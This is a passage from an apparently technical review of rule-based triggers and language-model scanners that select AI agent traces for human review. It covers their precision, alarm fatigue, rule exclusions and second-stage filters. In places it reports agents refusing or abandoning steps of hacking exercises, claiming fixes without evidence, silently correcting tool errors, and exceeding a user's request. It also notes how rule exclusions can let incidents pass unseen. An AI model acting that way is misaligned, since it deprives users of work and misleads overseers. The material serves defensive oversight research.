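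How often the rule matched also depended on the task. In arithmetic, three models repeated between 41% and 70% of the calculations that had come back wrong. Adeniji and colleagues then gave five models chemistry questions that required the same calculator for molecular energies, and none repeated a faulty calculation. This is probably because a model can tell without a tool that 2 × 3 is not 5, but cannot check an energy with four decimal places that way. Testing the rule only on arithmetic would have given a poor estimate of how often it would match on the chemistry questions.

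Rules that check tool calls also depend on the software that records those calls. In 359 chemistry traces from the model gpt-oss-20b, the server failed to recognise a tool call and returned it as plain text. A rule that searches structured calls would miss that attempted call.

In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) used a program called TraceProbe to apply fixed rules to a larger collection of 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in Python software. The runs cover 500 tasks and five combinations of model and agent software. TraceProbe sorts each step into one of nine types, such as a search, a file read or a file write, and then applies rules with set thresholds.

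The table shows the seven rules that read only structured events. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of flagged runs that failed. Of all 2,500 runs, 27% failed.

| Rule | Criterion | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Flagged runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool oscillation | At least two read–write–read cycles on one file, where the write failed or the agent reversed it | 5.0% | 8.8% | 40% |
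| No plan | At least five file writes with no earlier use of a planning tool | 9.1% | 13.3% | 36% |
| Search loop | At least 10 searches or file reads in a row, with no file write or test command between them | 41.1% | 56.1% | 34% |
| Repeated reading | The same file read three times within 10 actions, with no write to it in between | 34.0% | 44.7% | 33% |
| Repeated search | The same search query twice within 10 actions | 9.6% | 11.4% | 31% |
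| Shell instead of tool | A shell command for reading or searching when the agent has a dedicated tool | 15.0% | 14.9% | 27% |
| No final test | No test command among the final five actions that follow the last change to the code | 63.2% | 58.2% | 26% |

None of these rules predicts failure well. Of the runs with a search loop, 34% failed, compared with 27% of all runs. Tool oscillation does somewhat better but flags fewer than one in ten failed runs. Runs without a final test were slightly less likely to fail than average.

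Part of the difference comes from task difficulty. Search loops appeared in 34% of runs on easy tasks and 68% of runs on hard ones, and agents fail hard tasks more often regardless of how they search. Shu and colleagues therefore describe the flags as clues for choosing which runs to inspect, not as explanations of individual failures.

The team then tested the rules, without changing the thresholds, on 1,330 runs from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Search loops were again more common in failed runs, but tool oscillation, the best rule in the table, was now more common in successful ones. The no-plan rule seemed to detect which agent software was used more than how the agent behaved. With the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, it flagged 49.6% of runs in Claude Code and 0.4% in a rival program, OpenCode.

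Shu and colleagues report no human review of these flags. A program can count ten searches in a row, but a person would have to judge whether they were a problem. Task failure is also a poor substitute for a reviewer's judgment of harm, because an agent can fail a task harmlessly, or complete it while deleting a colleague's files.

*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to find wasted work in 1,815 runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, the program combines several successful runs into a reference and does not count a step as waste if the reference contains it. This makes the rules fairer to agents that take an unusual but valid route, but limits them to tasks that other agents have already solved several times.

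Of the 1,815 runs, 37% failed. The last column is again calculated from the published rates.

| Flag | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged | Flagged runs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary exploration | 6.1% | 9.6% | 48% |
| Cyclic patterns | 33.6% | 44.5% | 44% |
| Regression loops | 38.7% | 39.5% | 38% |
| Blind retries | 46.0% | 44.9% | 37% |
| Redundant steps | 50.7% | 47.6% | 36% |

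The last three flags are nearly useless for finding failures. The first flag, for opening files that no successful run needed, does better but catches only a tenth of the failed runs.

AgentLens also scores the quality of successful runs. It rates 229 of them as ideal and 122 as "lucky", meaning the agent reached a working fix through a poor process. All five kinds of waste were less common in the lucky runs than in the ideal ones. Regression loops, for example, appeared in 18% of lucky runs and 48% of ideal runs. This is probably because ideal runs tend to be longer, so they have more chances to match a rule. A team that reviewed successful runs with waste flags first would therefore start with many of the best ones.

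The number of wasted steps was more informative for blind retries, where an agent repeats similar actions until one works. When blind retries occurred, they wasted an average of 11.4 steps in lucky runs and 2.7 in ideal runs. For this behaviour, a threshold on wasted steps would probably select runs for review better than a rule that matches any retry.

People did not check the flags or the "lucky" verdicts. A program sorted the 122 lucky runs into five categories, one of which is for agents that took a different but valid approach. That category has 15 runs, so by the paper's own account, about 12% of the lucky runs did not have a poor process. Ten tasks account for 63% of the lucky runs.

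To check the step labels that AgentLens uses as input, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. They reached a consensus on 192 steps, and AgentLens's labels matched the consensus on 93.8% of those. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) reports a similar check of a program that sorts the actions of coding agents, with a kappa above 0.85 on 500 randomly chosen steps.

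Rules like these need accurate step labels, but accurate labels do not guarantee accurate flags. At 93.8% accuracy per step, ten labels in a row would all be correct only about 53% of the time if the errors are independent. Even with perfect labels, a person would have to judge whether the flagged pattern mattered.

### Rules that read free text

Dubois and colleagues used the simplest rule of this kind, searching for refusals with the terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They had 1,247 transcripts from four models on 15 hacking exercises, and the scores were lower than expected. When they read some of the low-scoring runs, they found that agents had called key steps too dangerous or had stopped halfway through.

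The search found a few refusals but missed others with different wording. For example, it would not match "I won't continue with this step." The guide does not report how many transcripts the search flagged, how many of those were real refusals, or how many refusals it missed, so the search's PPV and sensitivity are unknown.

The same terms can also match harmless text. In a hacking exercise, an agent might well write that a function is dangerous because it does not check the length of its input, or that it was not able to connect to a server.

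No list of phrases can catch an agent that stops working without giving a reason. A rule on structured events might catch some of these runs, for instance by flagging any run that ended long before its limit without a submitted answer. It would also flag agents that had really run out of ideas, and a reviewer would have to separate the two.

Free text is much easier to search when the developer controls its format. The correct-answer rule in the calculator audit searches the agent's final message. It works because the prompt told the agents to write "FINAL ANSWER:" before the number. Both blind annotators agreed with the rule on all 40 traces.

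Agents do not always follow such an instruction. Llama 3.1 70B left out the answer line in 25 of 840 chemistry traces, and in 17 of those it had stated the correct value in ordinary prose. The researchers also had to add a case for answers such as "192 million", where the number is wrong without the word after it. A developer could similarly require agents to write a fixed phrase whenever they decline a step, but some refusals would still lack it.

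### Rules that combine tool calls and text

The fault-impact rule shows how much a measurement can change when only the rule changes. The pilot traces from Nemotron 3 Ultra contained 155 wrong calculator results, and the first version of the rule could not classify the outcome of 56 of them. Reviewing traces revealed that the rule missed values that the agent had put into a longer expression or restated in its text. It also parsed "200-142-16" as the numbers 200, −142 and −16, so it did not detect that the agent had reused 142.

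After the researchers fixed these gaps, the number of undecided cases fell from 56 to 6 out of the same 155 events. For gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 12 to 2 out of 17, although the agents' behaviour was identical in both analyses. An organisation that revised a rule between two monthly reports could easily mistake the effect for a change in its agents, unless it also ran the new version on the earlier month's log.

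The revised rule agreed with the reviewer on all 19 traces where a comparison was possible. Adeniji and colleagues treat this agreement as an upper limit, because those traces had prompted the revision. The rule agreed with one blind annotator on 17 of 20 traces and with the other on 17 of 18.

The quiet-replacement rule flags runs in which an agent corrects a tool's wrong result without mentioning it. In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 without repeating the calculation or commenting on the error. The final answer was right, so checking only the answer would not reveal the error. The rule flagged 10% to 85% of the wrong results it could classify, depending on the model. The higher figures may be too high because some models do not return their reasoning, and an agent may have noted the error there.

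The test of this rule is the best in the audit because the researchers randomly sampled both flagged and unflagged events. They drew 30 of the 1,020 flagged events and 30 of 2,148 unflagged ones, shuffled them, and hid the flags from the two annotators.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged events confirmed | 20 of 23 | 21 of 28 |
| PPV | 87% | 75% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 50% | 71% |

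The PPVs leave out flagged events that an annotator could not judge. Counting those as unconfirmed lowers the figures to 67% and 70%.

The sensitivities are weighted because unflagged events outnumber flagged ones. The published figures imply that Annotator 1 found a quiet replacement in 10 of the 24 unflagged events they could judge. Scaled up to all unflagged events, that is about 895 missed events, compared with about 887 that the rule caught.

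Most of the rule's apparent misses came from a disagreement over the definition. In 8 of the 10 misses based on Annotator 1's labels, the agent had repeated the same calculation, which the rule's definition excludes. Excluding those eight raises the rule's sensitivity from 50% to 83%. Annotator 2 judged all eight the way the rule did. The two annotators agreed on only 24 of the 42 events that both could judge (kappa 0.17), although they almost always agreed on which value the agent went on to use.

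**Claims of success.** TraceProbe has a rule to catch agents that claim success without evidence. It flags a run if the final message contains a word such as "fixed", "done" or "resolved" and no successful test command follows the last change to the code. The rule flagged 7.6% of successful runs and 9.5% of failed ones. Those rates imply that about 32% of the flagged runs had failed, compared with 27% of all runs.

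The second condition of the rule for claims of success, which checks commands, may have contributed little. TraceProbe recognised a test command near the end of about 38% of runs, but a passing test command in fewer than 3%. Since 73% of the runs produced a working fix, nearly all of the agents' own tests probably didn't fail, and the program may have been unable to recognise most passes. If the rule relies on the same labels, this condition is almost always met, and the flag depends mainly on the wording of the final message. A team could find this kind of fault by counting separately how often each condition of a rule is met.

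### Flagged traces compared with random ones

The most direct way to test a trigger is to compare the traces it selects with an equal number chosen at random. The software vendor Plano reports such a comparison for its method, which attaches simple signals to traces without calling a language model. The signals cover the conversation with the user, the agent's actions and the environment, and reviewers can filter traces by them. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, 82% of the traces selected using the signals were informative, compared with 54% of those chosen at random.

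The signals gave a modest gain, since a reviewer would need to read about 122 selected traces to find 100 informative ones, compared with 185 random traces. Because about 54% of random traces were informative, even perfect selection could improve on chance by a factor of only 1.85. "Informative" here means useful for improving an agent, which is a much broader category than an incident. The result therefore provides little evidence of how well the same signals would find one harmful run in 10,000.

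The other studies did not set out to make this comparison, but their published figures allow a rough version of it.

| Rule | What counts as a hit | Flagged | All | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Reviewer confirms a check | 25% | 7% | 3.4 |
| Quiet replacement, Annotator 2 | Annotator confirms it | 75% | 34% | 2.2 |
| Quiet replacement, Annotator 1 | Annotator confirms it | 87% | 56% | 1.5 |
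| Plano's signals | Trace is informative | 82% | 54% | 1.5 |
| Search loop (TraceProbe) | Run failed | 34% | 27% | 1.2 |
| Cyclic patterns (AgentLens) | Run failed | 44% | 37% | 1.2 |

The verification rule has the lowest PPV and the highest ratio in the table because real verification was rare among the reviewed traces. Its ratio is the least certain because it is based on four confirmed cases in a non-random sample. For Plano, the second percentage is for a random sample instead of all traces.

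The ratios are all far too low for finding rare incidents. If one trace in 1,000 contained an incident, a trigger 3.4 times better than chance would have a PPV of 0.34%, or about 290 flagged traces for each incident. These rules may have low ratios because they look for common behaviour, which limits how much they can improve on chance. A narrow rule for an unmistakable event, such as a command that drops a database table, could do far better, but none of these studies tested one.

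### Evidence from everyday use

The nearest figure from working agents comes from *TraceDance* (2026), an automated system that turns deployment traces into tests of particular behaviours. Two annotators checked whether the original trace showed the behaviour being tested in 100 of its test cases. Both confirmed it in 84 cases. They gave 179 positive verdicts out of 200, so they disagreed on 11 cases and both rejected five. The share confirmed rises to 95% if one annotator's confirmation is enough.

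This shows that people can check automatically selected deployment traces and often confirm them. But the annotators judged finished test cases, so the 84% applies to the output of the whole system and is not the PPV of a fixed trigger. It also does not measure how many traces with the same behaviour the system missed.

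## What can be done when triggers flag more than people can read?

Reviewing the 1,200 flags in the running example at 20 minutes each would take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. A team with less time has to shorten the list or leave part of it unread. To choose sensibly, it needs to know how useful it is to read a flag.

### When is a flag worth reading?

A flag is worth reading when the expected value of doing so exceeds the cost:

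```
PPV × value of finding the incident > cost of reviewing one flag
```

Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and each review takes 20 minutes, so a review costs $20. If a trigger has a PPV of 2%, reviewers read an average of 50 flags for each incident they find, at a cost of $1,000. That is well worth paying to discover that an agent deleted a production database while a backup still exists, but far too much to discover a stray temporary file. The values below are invented.

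| Incident | Value of finding it | Expected value per flag at a PPV of 2% | Lowest PPV that justifies a $20 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted database, backup still available | $50,000 | $1,000 | 0.04% |
| Stray temporary file | $50 | $1 | 40% |

The value of finding an incident can be much smaller than the harm it caused. If a database's users notice missing data within minutes, a reviewer who finds the loss a week later adds little. Repeated flags are also less valuable. Once the first flag from a faulty script has led to a repair, the team learns almost nothing from the tenth.

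No single minimum PPV suits both rows of the table. Some hospital researchers use a cut-off of 20%, although only one of the 100 studies that Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues reviewed explicitly set it as the acceptable level for a whole tool. If each review costs $20, a 20% cut-off is right only for incidents worth $100 to find.

If reviewers cannot read every flag that passes this test, they should start with those that return the most per hour. A trigger with a PPV of 40% for incidents worth $500 to catch returns $200 per flag. The database trigger returns $1,000 per flag, so reviewers should read its flags first, even though 49 out of 50 are false alarms.

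### What false alarms do to reviewers

The calculation assumes that a reviewer who has dismissed 49 false alarms will still recognise the incident in the fiftieth flag. Research on alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alarms after receiving too many, gives some reason to doubt that the reviewer will.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians' software showed them about 1.3 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine. Their acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline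 over the following months.

These results suggest that the number of alerts and their repetition matter more than a heavy workload or growing familiarity. However, the study compared clinicians without assigning them different numbers of alerts. It also measured whether clinicians accepted alerts, not whether their decisions were correct, and a clinician may be right to reject a repeated reminder.

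Evidence from hospital wards is similar. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that looked at alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 positive ones. In some studies, staff ignored alarms or switched them off. People can also stop complaining about poor alerts because they don't rely on them. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that poor alerts caused no fatigue for this reason.

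*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites security analysts who felt their decisions got worse under sustained false alarms. This is weaker evidence than a measured drop in accuracy.

The size of the effect may differ for log reviewers, because reading flags is their main task, while most of these alerts interrupted people who were doing something else. Even if fatigue made reviewers overlook half of the incidents, the database trigger would return $500 for each $20 review. A program can easily reduce repetition by grouping flags with the same cause and showing them to the reviewer together.

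### Tightening the rule

The narrow exclusions in the deletion example raised PPV from 10% to 40% on the development records without excluding any incidents. But an exclusion that was safe at first may later exclude incidents, and people seldom go back to check.

*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, 2026) traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting cyberattacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. When a rule was the only one in the collection covering an attack technique, its exclusions lasted about as long as those on other rules, so maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest exclusions first.

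An ordinary program could satisfy 64.1% of the study's file-path exclusions just by choosing a suitable filename, though the study did not measure how many attacks the exclusions hid. An agent could satisfy an exclusion by accident. If the deletion trigger skipped every file whose name began with "tmp", it would miss an agent that saved a user's only results as `tmp_results` and later deleted them. An old exclusion may still be correct, but a team can limit this risk by giving each exclusion an expiry date.

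### Requiring two triggers, or ranking the flags

A team can also read only the traces flagged by both of two different triggers. Of the 1,200 flags in the running example, about 348 are incidents and 852 are false alarms. Suppose a second trigger matches half of the incidents and a tenth of the false alarms. Requiring both triggers leaves 259 flags with a PPV of 67%, but the team misses the other 174 incidents. The benefit depends on the two triggers having different causes of false alarms. If a nightly clean-up job sets off both, its false alarms will remain.

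Keeping every flag and using the second trigger to decide the reading order is usually safer. Security teams do something similar in *risk-based alerting*, where a program scores alerts on a few simple features. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) tested five such features on eight sets of alerts and scored the rankings by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

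| Basis for the ranking | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Severity level that the rule's author assigned | 0.72 |
| Number of different rules that matched on the same machine or address within an hour | 0.87 |
| Weighted combination of all five features | 0.92 |

The difference is large for a team that can read only the top tenth of its alerts. In a set with 44 real alerts among 9,186, the combination put 43 of them in the top tenth, while severity alone put about 29 there. In another set, with 51 real alerts among 1,819, the combination put 50 in the top tenth and severity alone put about eight, compared with about five for random ordering. Real alerts were so rare in the first set that even with the combination, the PPV of the top tenth was only about 5%.

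Seven of the eight sets came from test networks with simulated users. Most of the attacks had several steps, so different rules could match them. An agent that destroys a database with one command may set off only one rule, so a ranking based on the number of rules could put it near the bottom. Uetz and colleagues chose the weights for each set using the other seven, but three of the test networks supplied two sets each, so the weights were sometimes tested on a network that had also been used to choose them.

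Severity is still useful for agent triggers as an estimate of how much harm an incident would do. It doesn't measure how likely a flag is to be right, so a team should rank flags by severity multiplied by the trigger's positive predictive value (PPV).

Reviewers who read only the highest-ranked flags never learn what the rest contain. Reading a random sample avoids this problem but finds fewer incidents. With time for 300 of the 1,200 flags, reviewers who chose at random would find about 87 incidents and leave 261 unread, but they would have a sound estimate of the PPV. A team could divide its time, for instance by reading the 240 highest-ranked flags and a random 60 from the rest.

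### Adding a second stage

A second-stage filter examines each flagged trace more closely than the trigger did and passes on only the likelier incidents. It may be a classifier, a program that learns from traces that people have already labelled, or a language-model scanner. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of the incidents and rejects 70% of the false alarms:

```
incidents kept     = 348 × 0.90 = 313
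false alarms kept  = 852 × 0.30 = 256
flags to read      = 313 + 256  = 569
PPV                = 313 / 569  = 55%
incidents lost     = 348 − 313  = 35
```

The next table compares this filter with the other options, using the same invented log.

| Method | Flags to read | Hours | Incidents among them | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 1,200 | 400 | 348 | 29% |
| Read a random quarter | 300 | 100 | 87 | 29% |
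| Require a second trigger | 259 | 86 | 174 | 67% |
| Second-stage filter | 569 | 190 | 313 | 55% |

The filter saves about 210 hours of review but misses 35 incidents, or one for every six hours saved. Of the 631 flags it rejects, 5.5% are real incidents, so at $20 a review, finding one among them costs about $360. Reading the rejected flags is worthwhile if finding an incident is worth more than that. The filter therefore makes sense for minor incidents such as stray files, but not for serious ones such as deleted databases.

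A filter cannot recover incidents that the trigger never flagged. If the trigger's sensitivity is 73%, as in the earlier estimate based on one known miss, the two stages together catch only 66% of all incidents. A low PPV can also remain low after filtering. The same filter would raise a trigger PPV of 2% to only about 6%.

The team has to measure the 90% and 70% on flagged traces, because harmless traces that match a rule are harder to dismiss than other harmless traces. The team should also keep checking a random sample of the traces the filter rejects. Reading 100 of the 631 rejected traces would take 33 hours and turn up about five or six incidents if the filter worked as expected.

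### Evidence from hospital second stages

Zimolzak, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, applied classifiers to records from US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments. One e-trigger flagged patients who were sent home with dizziness and then admitted to hospital within 30 days with a stroke or a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. The other flagged patients who were sent home with abdominal pain and an abnormal temperature and then admitted within 10 days. Clinicians reviewed a random sample of the flagged records for missed opportunities to make the right diagnosis.

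| | Dizziness | Abdominal pain |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged records reviewed | 82 | 104 |
| Missed diagnoses | 39 | 31 |
| PPV of the trigger alone | 48% | 30% |
| Missed diagnoses that the classifier kept | 36 | 26 |
| False alarms that it kept | 3 | 2 |
| PPV after the classifier | 92% | 93% |

These excellent results are probably too optimistic, even though the classifiers overlooked three missed diagnoses in one group and five in the other. The researchers had few labelled records, so they combined their training and test records. A classifier with about 150 variables to choose from can fit 82 records closely without learning much that holds for new patients. The study also left out records in which the evidence of a missed diagnosis was unclear, which are the hardest to sort.

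Language models have produced much smaller gains. Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, tested six models on 288 flagged records from nine US hospitals. Two physicians had independently judged each record. On return visits, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the trigger's PPV from 11.0% to 19.4% while keeping 18 of 21 missed diagnoses. On transfers to intensive care, GPT-5 raised PPV from 18.6% to 54.5% but kept only six of 18 missed diagnoses.

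The models also gave each record a probability, so the researchers could set a stricter or looser cut-off. With the best model for each group and a cut-off that kept at least 80% of the missed diagnoses, physicians' reading time would have fallen from 24 hours to 12.2. The researchers chose the model and cut-off using the same records on which they calculated the saving, so it would probably be smaller on new records. The physicians needed a median of only five minutes per record, which also limits how much time a filter can save. The team last used these models in March 2026, and newer ones may do better.

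### Evidence from security alerts and agent traces

Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested a more thorough second stage at Amazon Web Services. Their agent searches cloud logs and account settings for evidence beyond the alert, then decides whether the alert is real. The test had 794 simulated cases, 475 with an attack and 319 with harmless activity that looked like one.

The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. A filter with those rates would cut the 1,200 flags in the running example to about 565, with a PPV of 60%, and discard about ten real incidents. It would leave reviewers about as much to read as the invented filter but discard fewer than a third as many incidents.

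Several details make the result less certain. The paper's figures for the four types of attack imply that the agent rejected about 69% of false alarms overall, not 73.4%. A language model generated the 794 cases as variations on 129 incident patterns, so they are less varied than 794 separate incidents would be. Begimher and colleagues say that human analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms, but those figures come from operational data, not from the same cases.

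The agent did worst on malicious programs, where it rejected only 47.8% of false alarms. The cloud logs did not record which programs ran on a machine or which files they changed. A team whose agent logs lack tool results would have the same difficulty.

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, which combines rules with a language model. A language model first proposes rules based on past traces, and developers can review these rules. The rules then stay fixed and mark steps whose output looks like a warning or an error. A program shortens the trace to at most 50,000 characters, keeping more of the marked steps than of the others. A language-model judge reads the shortened trace once and lists the steps where the agent went wrong.

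The researchers tested the system on 73 failed traces from two collections.

| Method | General tasks (44 traces) | Retail service (29 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 57% | 31% |
| Rules and one of four judges | 95–100% | 72–90% |

The percentages show how often each method reported at least one faulty step. In one retail case, a user wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of the order. The agent cancelled the whole order. The tool call succeeded, so there was no error message for a rule to match. The judge found the mistake by comparing the request with the result.

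Every trace in the test was a failure, so the table has no data on false alarms. A judge that reported a faulty step in every trace would score 100%. The test therefore gives no PPV and cannot show how well LiteTrajEval would separate real incidents from harmless flags.

Huawei, where Phan and colleagues work, also uses LiteTrajEval on an internal agent that diagnoses faults in a cloud platform and produces hundreds of traces a day. They report that the steps the judge picked out seemed plausible in a preliminary inspection. This shows that a company can run the system every day, but how often its verdicts are right is unknown because nobody has labelled the faulty steps in those traces.

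### Rules and language-model scanners compared

| | Fixed rule | Language-model scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Machine cost per trace | Close to zero | About 0.15 to 1.8 cents in the LiteTrajEval test |
| Repeatability | Same result every time | Result can change between runs |
| Explanation | The line that matched | A written reason, which may be wrong |
| Unforeseen incidents | Missed unless they happen to match | Sometimes found |
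| Needs a new test when | The agent, its tools or the log format change | Any of these change, or the scanner's model or prompt does |

Scanners are now cheap enough to read many logs in full. At the prices in the LiteTrajEval test, a scanner could read all 40,000 traces in the running example for $60 to $730, whereas human review would cost $800,000. Scanning the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would cost about $700,000 to $9 million, so rules are still clearly cheaper at that scale.

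For a smaller log, checking what the scanner reports costs more than running it. If the scanner rejected 73.4% of harmless traces, the same rate at which the Amazon agent rejected false alarms, it would still pass more than 10,000 harmless traces to reviewers. Ordinary traces are presumably easier to dismiss than the suspicious cases in that test, but even a 1% false-alarm rate would add about 400 flags. Narrowing the log with a rule first can therefore save more human time than machine time.

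A reviewer can check a rule's match in seconds. A scanner's explanation takes longer to verify but can be more useful, since it may connect a user's request with a mistake many steps later. Dubois and colleagues warn that scanners sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, and they recommend making the scanner cite the relevant lines. In their refusal study, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it. They also suggest running a scanner more than once, because inconsistent answers can reveal an unclear prompt.

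Scanners have their clearest advantage over rules with unforeseen incidents, as the cancelled order shows. Keyword rules also missed refusals whose wording their writers hadn't foreseen. A scanner with a fixed list of categories can overlook something new too, so Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category and asking for an explanation. Rules remain the better choice for unmistakable events such as a dropped database table, since a scanner might overlook one line in a long trace.

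Teams can retest a scanner whenever its model is updated, because a new model can change the results as much as a rewritten rule. Marks and colleagues gave every model the same prompt. Of the 18 missed diagnoses in patients who moved to intensive care, Claude Sonnet 4 found ten, its successor Sonnet 4.6 found four and GPT-5 mini found one. A hospital that changed models without retesting might have concluded that its doctors were making fewer errors.

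Measuring agreement with human reviewers would not have revealed the problem. GPT-5 mini agreed with the physicians most, with an average AC1 of 0.75, because it seldom reported a missed diagnosis and most records contained none. Sonnet 4 agreed least, at 0.31. A team that replaces its scanner's model should therefore rerun the scanner on known incidents and count how many it still finds.

A team can use rules and scanners together. For the deletion trigger, it could send every dropped database table straight to a reviewer and use a scanner to filter the other flags. It could also run the scanner on a random sample of unflagged traces. Any confirmed incident in that sample would show the team what its rule is missing.
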